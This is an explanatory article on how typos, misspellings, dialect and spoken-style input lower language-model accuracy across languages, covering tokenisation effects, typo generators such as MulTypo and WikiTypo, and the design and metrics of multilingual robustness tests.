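# Training language models on noisy text and testing their robustness across languages

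## How typing errors break language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots, translation services and coding assistants run on such models, and many of the requests they receive are typed by people, who hit the wrong key, leave letters out or type them in the wrong order. Researchers call these deviations from standard spelling or wording *noise*, unless the writer intended them to mislead the model. Human readers skim over most of them. Language models also handle many of them, but on average they answer worse than they do on *clean input*, the same text without the errors.

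Typing errors often reduce accuracy only slightly until they become frequent. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, all small by current standards, on English arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of keyboard error. The models lost about 3% of their accuracy on average. When the team added more errors, accuracy held steady until roughly 12% of the words contained one, then fell. With an error in every word, it dropped by 30 to 40 percentage points on a set of school arithmetic problems. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words did about twice the damage of one error in each of half the words, although the total number of errors was similar. Context can help a model recognise a slightly misspelled word, but it is little help with a badly misspelled one.

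### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, called tokens, and replaces each token with its number in that list. For each token number, the model looks up a vector, a row of numbers that it learned in training. It then computes only with these vectors and never receives the letters themselves. Most current models use *subword tokenisation*, in which a common word is usually one token and a rarer word is split into several frequent letter sequences.

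Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to draw up the list. It starts from single bytes (the computer's codes for letters or parts of letters), finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats until the list reaches its planned size. To encode a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. Whether a string gets its own token therefore depends on how often it occurs in the sample. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web text full of "teh" may well have a token for "teh".

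Most typos are too rare to have their own token. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits the typo into "do", "ct" and "ro". A person can still recognise the word, but the model receives two or three token numbers, none of which is the number for "doctor". It learned the vectors for those tokens from other words that contain the same fragments.

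Other errors disrupt the token sequence less. *Adv-BERT* (2020), a study of Google's early language model BERT, gives the example of "robustness", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "robust" and "ness". Typing an extra "s" at the end adds a third token, "s", but leaves the first two intact. Hu and colleagues found that this difference explains much of the damage to accuracy. Across their perturbations (deliberate changes to clean text that imitate noise), the share of original tokens preserved had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the number of new tokens did not predict it. Replacing letters at random reduced accuracy by 5.9%, while doubling a letter reduced it by only 1.4%.

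A wrong letter can change more of the token sequence than a missing word. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that, across five families of tokenisers, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The difference per edit is therefore nearer a factor of two or three. Their headline factor of 4 to 10 compares texts with the same *percentage* of characters or words corrupted. A text has several times more characters than words, so the texts with corrupted characters contain many more edits.

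Fragmentation is only part of the trouble. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of odd splits from that of wrong letters by cutting correctly spelled words in unusual places, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". Across 20 benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance with random cuts and 90.8% when every character stood alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%. The weakest of the three, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. A good model can evidently recognise a familiar word from unfamiliar parts if they spell it correctly, but a typo means they no longer do. Tao and colleagues add that what is lost matters as well as how many tokens change, since a word edit shifts the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that disturbs the same number of tokens.

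### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The models in that experiment were all *instruction-tuned*, and this made a difference. Developers first train a *base model*, which learns only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the passage, and the continuation may not be an answer. Developers then tune the base model by training it further on instructions paired with good answers. Instruction tuning is a type of fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

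Zheng and colleagues found that base models broke down when text was split into unusual tokens. The models produced words like "Yoou" and "haviin", apparently because they processed the tokens as misspellings and continued in the same style. This is roughly what one would expect from models trained to continue text. After instruction tuning, the models answered in normal English.

Instruction tuning does not necessarily protect models against typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on text with real letter errors. The tuned versions started with higher scores but often lost at least as much as the base versions.

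### Slips, misspellings, grammar, dialect and speech

"Noise" covers very different kinds of departure from the standard form. A typo in the narrow sense is a slip of the fingers by someone who knows the spelling. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the four usual forms with one sentence: a wrong key ("ideaa" for "ideas"), an extra key ("greenm"), a missing letter ("coorless") and two letters in the wrong order ("furioulsy"). A spelling mistake comes from a writer who thinks the wrong spelling is right. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language software, has one function for typical misspellings such as "difinately" and others for random slips ("Irland") and keyboard slips ("worf"). The difference probably matters to a model, since thousands of people write "difinately" and some of their writing will be in its training text.

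A grammatical error is often a correctly spelled word in the wrong form, or the wrong small word. Dialect and informal writing follow different norms, so they are not errors. To compare the effects, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters, identical except for their tokenisers. Native speakers wrote altered versions of 40 very easy questions in each language, such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the average *relative drop*, which is the score lost divided by the score on clean input.

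| Alteration | English | Turkish | Italian | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 18% | 24% | 18% | 26% |
| Spelling mistake | 14% | 22% | 9% | – |
| Grammatical error | 4% | 13% | 0% | – |
| Colloquial wording | 16% | 13% | – | 15% |
| Dialect | – | 15% | 12% | 30% |

With 40 underlying questions per language, a difference of a few points between two cells means little. Tokenisation can explain the larger contrasts. A grammatical slip in English usually replaces one intact word with another, but Turkish expresses its grammar through suffixes, so a slip changes the inside of a word. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits the correct "saatteki" (roughly "in the hour") into "sa", "atte", "ki" and the faulty "saatdeki" into "sa", "at", "deki", so changing one consonant moves the token boundaries.

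Speech recognition produces mostly correctly spelled words, but some are the wrong words, and the transcript may keep every "um" or lack punctuation. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) found that such errors harmed every model tested, with ChatGPT-3.5 as vulnerable as the open models. It separately treats scanning errors, in which software confuses characters that look alike, such as the letter O and the digit 0. Hu and colleagues measured a mean loss of 9.7% for spoken-style input, against 3.0% for keyboard errors. Without one drastic operation that compressed the whole question, the mean for spoken-style input is about 7%. Sound-alike words alone caused a loss of only 0.4%, though the test inserted at most three per question. Rephrasing a question the way people talk caused a loss of 7.4%, and deleting the fillers afterwards recovered none of it. The harm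 from spoken-style input seems to come from the wording, so a remedy for misspelled words may not help.

### Collected errors, manufactured errors and attacks

Researchers who study noise can either collect real errors or generate artificial ones. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) does both. *Natural noise* consists of errors that people made. The paper takes its French errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, its German errors from Wikipedia revisions and texts by language learners, and its Czech errors from essays by non-native writers. *Synthetic noise* is generated by rules. The paper's rules swap two inner letters ("noise" to "nosie"), shuffle all the inner letters ("nisoe"), shuffle the entire word ("iones") or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

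Typing errors sharply lowered the scores of a French translation system trained only on clean text. Its BLEU score, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 42.5 to 8.3 under simulated keyboard typos and to 17.4 under natural errors. The smaller drop does not show that natural errors are milder, because the simulated typos changed a letter in every word, while the natural errors affected only about 41% of the words in the French test set. Natural errors are also more varied. Czech writers, for example, confused voiced with voiceless consonants, chose wrong inflections and used colloquial forms. A program that shuffles letters would produce such errors only by chance.

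Reading text as characters does not help a model much if it has never been trained on misspelled words. Two of the three systems in this experiment built their input from single characters, and their scores collapsed too, which suggests that the tokeniser is not the only cause. On German, keyboard typos lowered the score of one of these two systems from 30.0 to 3.0, and that of the subword system from 34.2 to 0.6.

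All of these errors are accidents or imitations of accidents. An attack searches for the edit that most harms a particular model, so it can cause much larger drops in accuracy. In *Adv-BERT*, the model classified sentences as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy on clean input. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, to 69.0% with one in the word that most influenced the model's output, and to 91.7% with one in the least influential word. The researchers identified the most and least influential words from the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each part of the input. People typing in a hurry don't have this information, so their typos will on average have about the same effect as the random ones, and attack results, which measure the worst case, are a poor guide to ordinary use.

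### Two remedies, one of them untested

A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much under typos as the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used only 500 requests and a single random draw of typos, so the factor of nine is not reliable, but a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would have had no warning of the larger loss.

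Typing errors can have serious consequences when models give medical advice. *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, examines how non-clinical features of patients' messages affect a model's medical decisions. According to Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, typos, extra spaces and informal or dramatic language could make the treatment advice less accurate. Typos can also reduce performance more in other languages than in English. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested lost 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali, so their scores on clean English text overstate how well they work for someone typing Bengali in a hurry.

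Zhao and colleagues end by calling for *noise-aware training* and multilingual robustness evaluation. Noise-aware training is any training in which the model sees perturbed input so that it handles noisy input better later. Multilingual robustness evaluation means testing models on noisy input in many languages as well as on clean English. They do much of this evaluation themselves, using MulTypo, a typo generator they wrote, to test 18 models in 12 languages. However, they report no training on noisy text in either the main text or the appendices.

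Their results show that there is a problem, but not whether the proposed training would fix it. A model trained on swapped letters may learn to handle only swapped letters, while users will keep making errors that no training set contained, in languages that the training noise never covered. Noise-aware training is worthwhile only if it helps with those errors and works better than a larger model, a spelling corrector placed in front of the model, or a model that reads bytes and so has no subwords to break.

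## How typing errors are simulated

Noise-aware training and robustness testing both require the same text with and without errors. Such pairs are hard to collect because people who type a question badly seldom type it again correctly. Researchers therefore usually start from clean text and use a program to insert errors. These programs differ mainly in how much they rely on evidence about real writers to determine which words to alter and how. That evidence usually has to be collected separately for each language, so the most realistic programs tend to cover few languages.

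### Random letters and neighbouring keys

The simplest generator picks a word and a letter in it at random, then deletes the letter, replaces it, adds another after it or swaps it with the next one. It needs only an alphabet, so adapting it to a new language takes minutes. But typists who hit the wrong key tend to hit one near the key they intended, and random replacement rarely reproduces this. On an English keyboard, a letter has at most two neighbours in its own row, so a replacement drawn evenly from the other 25 letters will be one of them only about 7% of the time.

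Keyboard-neighbour edits instead take the wrong letter from a nearby key. The program therefore needs a map of the keyboard that typists of each language use, because German keyboards swap Y and Z, and Russian ones have different letters altogether. Such maps are easy to find, so this method is also easy to extend, at least to languages that people type letter by letter. Most people type Chinese by sound and then convert it into characters, so it needs a different approach.

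Neither method covers errors that writers make because they are mistaken about how a word is spelled. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real errors from their German collection and attributed 34% to pronunciation and 32% to missing letters. A rule that deletes letters can imitate the omissions, but the pronunciation errors are harder to simulate. Someone who writes "Tud" for "Tut" has picked a letter that sounds the same at the end of a German word, although the two keys are not next to each other. A program would need some model of German pronunciation to produce this kind of error other than by chance. With only about 40 errors, some of them made by language learners, the exact percentages don't mean much.

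### Lists of real misspellings

A program can also insert recorded errors without modelling how they arise. Belinkov and Bisk built tables pairing correct words with misspellings people had made. Their program replaced every word that had an entry, choosing at random if there were several misspellings. The French table covered 65,156 words, the Czech one 6,036 and the German one only 1,344. But the German table still altered 40% of the words in the test text, evidently because it contained many of the most common words. It altered 25% of the words longer than four letters. A short list therefore puts most of its errors in short, everyday words, although typists make more of their errors in long ones.

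Wikipedia is the usual source of real errors, because it keeps every earlier version of its articles and volunteers correct one another's spelling. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) compared consecutive versions, kept pairs of nearly identical sentences and extracted the words that differed. They also counted how often each error occurred, so that their program inserts common errors more often than rare ones.

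The method has trouble telling corrections from other edits. Many changes on Wikipedia update a fact or improve the wording, and filters let some of these through. In the Spanish entry for "de" ("of") that Cooper Stickland and colleagues give as an example, the program replaces the word with "del" ("of the") 52% of the time, "se" (a pronoun) 32% of the time and "en" ("in") 2% of the time. At least 86% of the "errors" for this word are therefore other correct Spanish words. Some will be grammatical mistakes, but few can be typing slips.

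To check the result, the team asked language experts to imagine a user who was in a hurry, careless or not a native speaker, and to judge whether that person might have typed the damaged sentences. The highest share of altered words that the experts still found realistic was 20% in German, 10% in French and Spanish, and 5% in Hindi. Chinese and Japanese fell short of the 95% realism that the team required, and it dropped both. (German, at 94.5%, stayed in.)

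Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built a similar list called WikiTypo, partly because company policies restricted access to the earlier data. They inspected 320,000 pages, took the words that editors had removed and added, and kept pairs whose words differed by a single letter edit, contained no special characters and had at least two letters each. This gave 15,000 entries for German, 14,900 for French, 9,370 for English, 8,200 for Spanish, 4,060 for Turkish and 3,300 for Hindi.

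The one-letter rule is simple enough to apply to any language with a large Wikipedia, but it misses some real typos and lets in some edits that aren't typos. The team measured the difference between words by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, so the list cannot include "teh" for "the", a typical typo. The rule also admits any edit that turns one real word into a similar one. In the paper's examples, German "hören" ("hear") becomes "hörten" ("heard"), and the Hindi word for "and" becomes a form of the verb "keep". Misspelled names are rare in the list, so the team had to use a keyboard simulator for a test made up largely of names.

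Hagiwara and Mita (2020) used a stricter filter in *GitHub Typo Corpus*. They collected more than 350,000 edits in over 15 languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and trained classifiers on a small hand-labelled sample to separate typos from other changes. This approach requires hand-labelling for each language. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) gives the engineering effort that real errors require as one reason to keep them for testing and train on artificial ones. The supply of real errors also varies by language. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found 330,000 error pairs for German but only 40,000 for Hindi.

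### Error rates learned from corrected texts

A list of errors can reproduce only the errors it contains. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how often people make each type of error, and its program, KaziText, generates new errors at those rates. The rates come from texts in which annotators have marked and corrected every mistake. Researchers normally use such texts to train grammar checkers.

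KaziText simulates eight types of error: missing accents and similar marks, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common substitutions of words or phrases, such as "a" for "the". Some misspellings are themselves real words, such as "brake" for "break". For each group of writers, the program estimates how often each type occurs and stores these frequencies as a profile. It also measures how unevenly errors are spread. When it adds errors to a text, it first draws an error rate for each sentence, so that some sentences have almost no errors and others have many, as in real writing.

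This method imitates a wider range of human errors than the others described here, and it takes the most work to extend. The code contains no language-specific rules, but each new language needs a corpus corrected by trained annotators. Náplava and colleagues had such corpora for Czech, English, German and Russian. Most of the text came from people learning the language, and the only corpus of English by native speakers had 988 sentences. Learners' essays probably contain more wrong articles and word endings, and fewer typos, than fluent speakers' messages to a chatbot.

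Error rates in these corpora ranged from 4.7% of words for native English-speaking students to 22.1% for learners of Czech. Matching the error rate may matter more than matching the mixture of error types. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise is far more important. When they increased it, scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of altered words, and they fell in similar ways for groups of writers who made different mixtures of errors. Their results include exceptions, however. Removing every accent from informal Czech, as many people do online, lowered a translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points.

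### The MulTypo algorithm

MulTypo, a generator by Zhao and colleagues, imitates only slips on a physical keyboard, but it doesn't need a collection of errors. This lets it cover 12 languages in several scripts. Its rules come from published research on typing. Given a text and a typo rate, it works as follows.

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result. This is the number of typos to insert.
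2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. For a word *w*, the probability is √|*w*| divided by the sum of the square roots for all words in the text. It passes over one-letter words and words that express numbers.
3. It picks one of four operations. Replacement, deletion and transposition (swapping two letters) each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%, since people add letters less often.
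4. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, so the algorithm never selects it. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights in between rising evenly.
5. It applies the operation. A replacement or an inserted letter comes from the key directly to the left or right in the same row. A swap is possible only between letters that a touch typist hits with different hands, because swaps tend to happen when the hands get out of step.
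6. It checks the result. If the word has not changed, or if a second typo would undo the first, it tries another operation.
7. It halves the weight of the word it has just damaged, to spread the typos out, and returns to step 2 until it has inserted enough typos or run out of attempts.

Zhao and colleagues use the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously" for their illustrations. Its words have 9, 5, 5, 5 and 9 letters. The square roots of these lengths are 3 for the long words and about 2.236 for the short ones, and they add up to 12.708. Dividing each root by this sum gives "Colorless" and "furiously" a probability of about 0.236 each of being chosen for a typo, and the other three words about 0.176 each. At a typo rate of 0.4, the five-word sentence gets two typos.

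Suppose the first error falls on "furiously". The algorithm has a one-in-six chance of selecting the final "y" and a one-in-twelve chance of selecting the "u" after the "f". If it swaps "s" and "l", which are typed with different hands, the result is "furioulsy". It could not swap "i" and "o", because the right hand types both. In "green", the left hand types every letter but the last, so the only possible swap inside the word gives "grene".

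The weight of "furiously" now drops from 3 to 1.5, which lowers the total weight to 11.208. The probability that the second typo falls in "furiously" is about 0.134, while the probability for "Colorless" rises to 0.268 and for each short word to about 0.200. If the second typo adds an "m" after the "n" of "green", the model receives "Colorless greenm ideas smell furioulsy".

The simulation deliberately sacrifices some realism by protecting numbers from typos. A typo that turns one number into another changes the question, so a model that then gives a different answer has not necessarily misread anything. The rule also covers any word that contains a protected string. Taken literally, it exempts "money" (which contains "one"), "often" ("ten") and "weight" ("eight"). The French list includes "un", which is also the indefinite article.

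Adding a language takes little work. Users of the published package, *MULTYPO* (from the developers' GitHub account, cisnlp), specify the keyboard's rows, the keys that belong to each hand and the words to protect. The package can also draw wrong letters from the row above or below, which the paper's algorithm does not do, so that setting matters for anyone reproducing the published results. The paper uses the same operation probabilities and position weights for every language. This keeps the method simple to extend, but it assumes that people typing Tamil and people typing French make the same kinds of errors. MulTypo also leaves out touchscreens and automatic correction, so it misses much of what happens when people type on a phone.

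### Do the errors look human?

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether typos looked natural. Each person saw 30 sentences in random order. MulTypo had added typos to 15 of them, and a random generator had added typos to the other 15 using the same four operations but no keyboard constraints. Each group of 15 had five sentences at each of three typo rates: 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The table gives the average number of sentences, out of 15, that people judged natural, and the share of judges who had only a basic command of the language.

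| Language | MulTypo | Random | Judges with basic command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.2 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| English | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0 of 28 |
| Hebrew | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6 of 15 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 7.7 | 4 of 15 |
| French | 9.6 | 6.7 | 5 of 15 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 6.7 | 5 of 15 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.3 | 2 of 15 |
| Bengali | 8.9 | 6.2 | 8 of 15 |
| Georgian | 8.9 | 7.3 | 9 of 15 |
| Greek | 8.1 | 5.9 | 4 of 15 |
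| Tamil | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3 of 15 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4 of 15 |

MulTypo did better in eleven of the twelve languages, and all eleven differences are statistically significant. In Arabic, the random errors did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The accompanying text still gives the result as six of seven languages, apparently left over from the first version, in which Zhao and colleagues reported only seven. Judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same instructions, also significantly favored MulTypo in every language except Arabic.

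The keyboard rules clearly make the errors more believable in most languages, but it is harder to tell how believable they are in absolute terms. Even in the best cases, people rejected about a third of the MulTypo sentences, partly because the typo rates were high and few people would expect someone to make seven typos in ten words. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges knew the language only at a basic level, so they may not know which typos its typists make. The experiment shows that MulTypo's errors look more human than random noise. Its biggest gap is that the judges never saw genuine typos, so it can't show how close MulTypo's errors come to real ones.

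### Which errors do the most damage?

A generator can also be realistic in another sense, if its errors lower a model's scores as much as real errors would. Zhao and colleagues tested this on one model, the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, using random errors, WikiTypo and MulTypo in English, German, French and Hindi. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), reading comprehension, exam questions, school arithmetic and translation. Higher scores mean the errors did less damage.

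| Typo rate and generator | Inference | Reading | Exam questions | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 56.3 | 74.8 | 35.7 | 46.9 | 35.5 |
| 10%, WikiTypo | 57.7 | 73.1 | 37.8 | 53.3 | 35.2 |
| 10%, MulTypo | 55.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 35.4 |
| 40%, random | 48.8 | 63.2 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| 40%, WikiTypo | 50.2 | 63.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| 40%, MulTypo | 49.3 | 64.9 | 37.5 | 42.7 | 31.4 |
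| 70%, random | 40.7 | 56.2 | 30.6 | 12.0 | 24.2 |
| 70%, WikiTypo | 38.8 | 52.7 | 30.5 | 16.4 | 22.5 |
| 70%, MulTypo | 43.2 | 61.9 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

MulTypo has the highest score, and so the mildest effect, in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It lies between random errors and WikiTypo in two and has the lowest score in one. Zhao and colleagues write that the damage from MulTypo generally lies between that of the other two, but their figures do not support this. Random errors and WikiTypo are about equally harmful, with WikiTypo ahead in eight cases and behind in seven.

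The team attributes the mild effect to familiarity, since the model's training text probably contained similar typos and the model learned to handle them. A second experiment, on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, is compatible with this. Random errors lowered its scores more than MulTypo did, and the difference was significant for reading and arithmetic at every typo rate and for translation at the highest. The differences for inference and exam questions were not significant. But familiarity cannot explain the WikiTypo results. WikiTypo consists largely of words that people really wrote, which should be at least as common in training text as program-generated typos, so it should do the least damage if familiarity were the main factor.

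Changes of meaning are a more likely reason. Zhao and colleagues mention in a footnote that WikiTypo replaces some words with others of different meaning. If an edit turned "hot" into "not", even a perfect reader might answer wrongly, and the lost point would not measure how well the model handles typos. MulTypo's protection of numbers probably matters too. The widest gap in the table is in arithmetic at the 70% rate, where the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo, 16.4 with WikiTypo and 12.0 with random errors. WikiTypo does alter numbers. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used it to add errors to an English inference test, an automatic tagger labelled 155 of those errors as numerals. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their random generator left numbers unchanged. Numbers are unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since MulTypo was also clearly milder in reading and translation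 at that rate.

The low damage is therefore poor evidence that MulTypo is realistic. MulTypo may well imitate finger slips accurately, in which case WikiTypo overstates their harm. But people also misspell words they do not know, choose wrong endings and type one word for another. WikiTypo contains some of these errors, while MulTypo excludes them by design. A test that uses MulTypo alone will probably understate the effect of finger slips and these other errors combined.

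How much the choice of generator matters in practice depends on the typo rate. In the corpora of Náplava and colleagues, learners of Czech made the most errors, getting 22.1% of their words wrong. The experts who worked with Cooper Stickland and colleagues accepted at most 20% as realistic. Only the 10% rows of the table fall within that range. At 10%, the three generators give scores within four points of one another for inference, reading and translation, so the choice hardly matters for those tasks. But for exam questions and arithmetic, the gap between MulTypo and random errors is about seven points.

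## How a robustness test is built across languages

Generating typos is not enough to find out whether they harm a model more in Bengali than in English. If the Bengali questions are harder, or the Bengali typos destroy more of the meaning, the model may lose more points for reasons that have little to do with how well it reads misspelled Bengali. Test designers try to rule out these explanations, but most methods for doing so have drawbacks.

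### Choosing the questions and where to put the errors

Most multilingual tests use parallel tasks, in which every language has the same questions in translation. Zhao and colleagues sampled the same items in every language that a task covered, but only reading comprehension and translation cover all 12 languages. Their Bengali average contains no inference questions, and their Greek average contains no arithmetic or exam questions, so comparing the two languages also means comparing different sets of tasks.

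A prompt usually contains instructions and a question, and often a few solved examples. Zhao and colleagues left the instructions clean, because a garbled instruction could change the task itself. They put typos into the questions and the solved examples, but not into the examples' answers. In reading comprehension, the typos could fall in the passage, the question or the answer options. The passage is the longest part, so most typos fall there, often in sentences that are irrelevant to the question. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) rewrote the question in a regional dialect and left the passage unchanged, so every change affected words that the model needed.

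MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. A tester can also keep the order and labels of the answer options fixed, so that the right answer stays the same.

### How much noise is the same amount?

Robustness tests usually apply the same typo rate in every language, but languages use different numbers of words for the same content. In the inference test that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used, the average item has 20 words in Turkish and 31 in Hindi, so a rate of one typo per ten words produces about two typos in Turkish and three in Hindi.

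A program may also alter fewer words than the tester requests. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues set their program to alter a fifth of the words, up to four per text, but it could alter only words with an entry in their list of misspellings. On the inference test, it altered 9% of the words in Hindi, 14% in English and 15% in Turkish. The language model XLM-R lost 9.6 points in English and only 5.4 in Turkish, which had slightly more noise. The quantity of noise therefore can't be the main reason for the large losses in English, which the team attributes to both the quantity and the type of noise.

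Ideally, the damaged text would be equally hard for native readers of each language. A tester could ask these readers to restore the damaged sentences, then adjust the typo rate until the readers succeeded equally often in every language. Neither team did this. The naturalness ratings that Zhao's team collected are no substitute, because a typo can look natural and still make a word unreadable.

Tran and colleagues instead measured the shift using a small language model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. On average, perplexity was twice as high for the dialect versions as for standard Vietnamese. The ratio ranged from 0.93 for northern dialect to 3.3 for one group of central dialects. Perplexity takes little compute, but it measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model, which may differ from how hard the text is for a Vietnamese reader.

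### Sound answers, native questions and memorised tests

Even careful changes can alter the meaning of a question. Tran and colleagues had two reviewers check each of their 2,400 dialect versions, all written by people from the relevant regions. The reviewers judged that 6.5% had lost the original meaning and another 21.4% only partly preserved it. The ten models scored an average of 2.8 percentage points lower on the dialect versions. If the faulty versions stayed in the test, they could account for much of that drop.

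Translated questions make languages comparable, but the translation may add noise. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues machine-translated English voice commands into five languages. In one example, the "clean" Hindi sentence has a verb that doesn't agree with "I", and the translation system has translated part of an album title that it left in English elsewhere. The Vietnamese test avoids this problem by using questions from Vietnamese social media, news, Wikipedia and school reading. But those questions have no counterparts in other languages, so the test can't show whether Vietnamese speakers fare worse than speakers of other languages.

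Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can make a model look more robust if it recognises a memorised question despite heavy typos, or less robust if the typos hide the match. To reduce the risk, Zhao and colleagues added 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Scores generally fell as typos increased on these problems too, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the main result. But with only 60 problems, each answer changes the score by 1.7 points.

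The last decision is how to distinguish a real drop in performance from chance. Repeating the test with new random typos shows how much the score depends on where the typos fall, and averaging the runs reduces that effect. A paired significance test compares the results on each question with and without noise, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

### Measuring the loss

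In these formulas, *S*₀ is the score on clean input, *S*ᵣ is the score at typo rate *r*, *c* is the score expected from guessing, and *N* is the number of questions.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *S*₀ − *S*ᵣ |
| Relative drop | (*S*₀ − *S*ᵣ) / *S*₀ |
| Drop above chance | (*S*₀ − *S*ᵣ) / (*S*₀ − *c*) |
| Slope | Σ *r*(*S*ᵣ − *S*₀) / Σ *r*², summed over the rates tested |
| Flip rate | number of questions whose answer changes / *N* |
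| Brier score | average over questions of Σ (*p* − *y*)², summed over the options |
| Calibration error | Σ (*n* / *N*) × abs(accuracy − confidence), summed over confidence bands |

A five-point drop matters more for a model that started at 20% than for one that started at 90%. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to divide the dialect score by the standard-language score. The resulting ratio equals 1 minus the relative drop.

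The relative drop can understate a model's loss when scores are close to chance. On a task with three possible answers, guessing earns 33.3%. A fall from 40% to 37% is a relative drop of only 7.5%, but the model has lost 3 of its 6.7 points above chance, or 45%. A model that only guesses appears perfectly robust. The smallest model that Tran and colleagues tested scored exactly 33.0% on three-way inference in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialect groups.

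Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison between tasks. When Zhao and colleagues raised the rate of MulTypo errors from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3's inference score fell from 55.8% to 43.2%, a relative drop of 23%, and its arithmetic score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a relative drop of 28%. Inference looks more robust on these raw scores, but they include lucky guesses, which are common in inference and rare in arithmetic. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the relative drop is 56% for inference and still only about 28% for arithmetic.

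A robustness test can summarise results from many typo rates as the slope of a line. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words and fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET, a translation quality score produced by a trained model. They gave COMET the clean source text so that typos could not distort the scoring. The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. For swapped letters in English-to-French translation, it was −71.0 for a small older system and −4.5 for GPT-3.5, although their scores on clean text differed by only about one point.

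This measure is not very informative about ordinary typing because its formula gives high typo rates much more weight than low ones. If the rates rise in steps of ten points, rates of 70% and above determine about three-quarters of the slope, while 10% and 20% together determine about 1%. A model that handles occasional typos well and fails only when typos are very dense would still get a poor slope.

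Counting flips shows changes in a model's answers that average accuracy hides. A harmful flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. The drop in correct answers is the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones, so a model can change many answers and keep nearly the same score.

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and a lower score is better. It is the sum of (*p* − *y*)² over the options, where *p* is the probability of an option and *y* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 80%, its score for the question is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If typos lower that probability to 60%, the model still answers correctly, but its score rises to 0.32.

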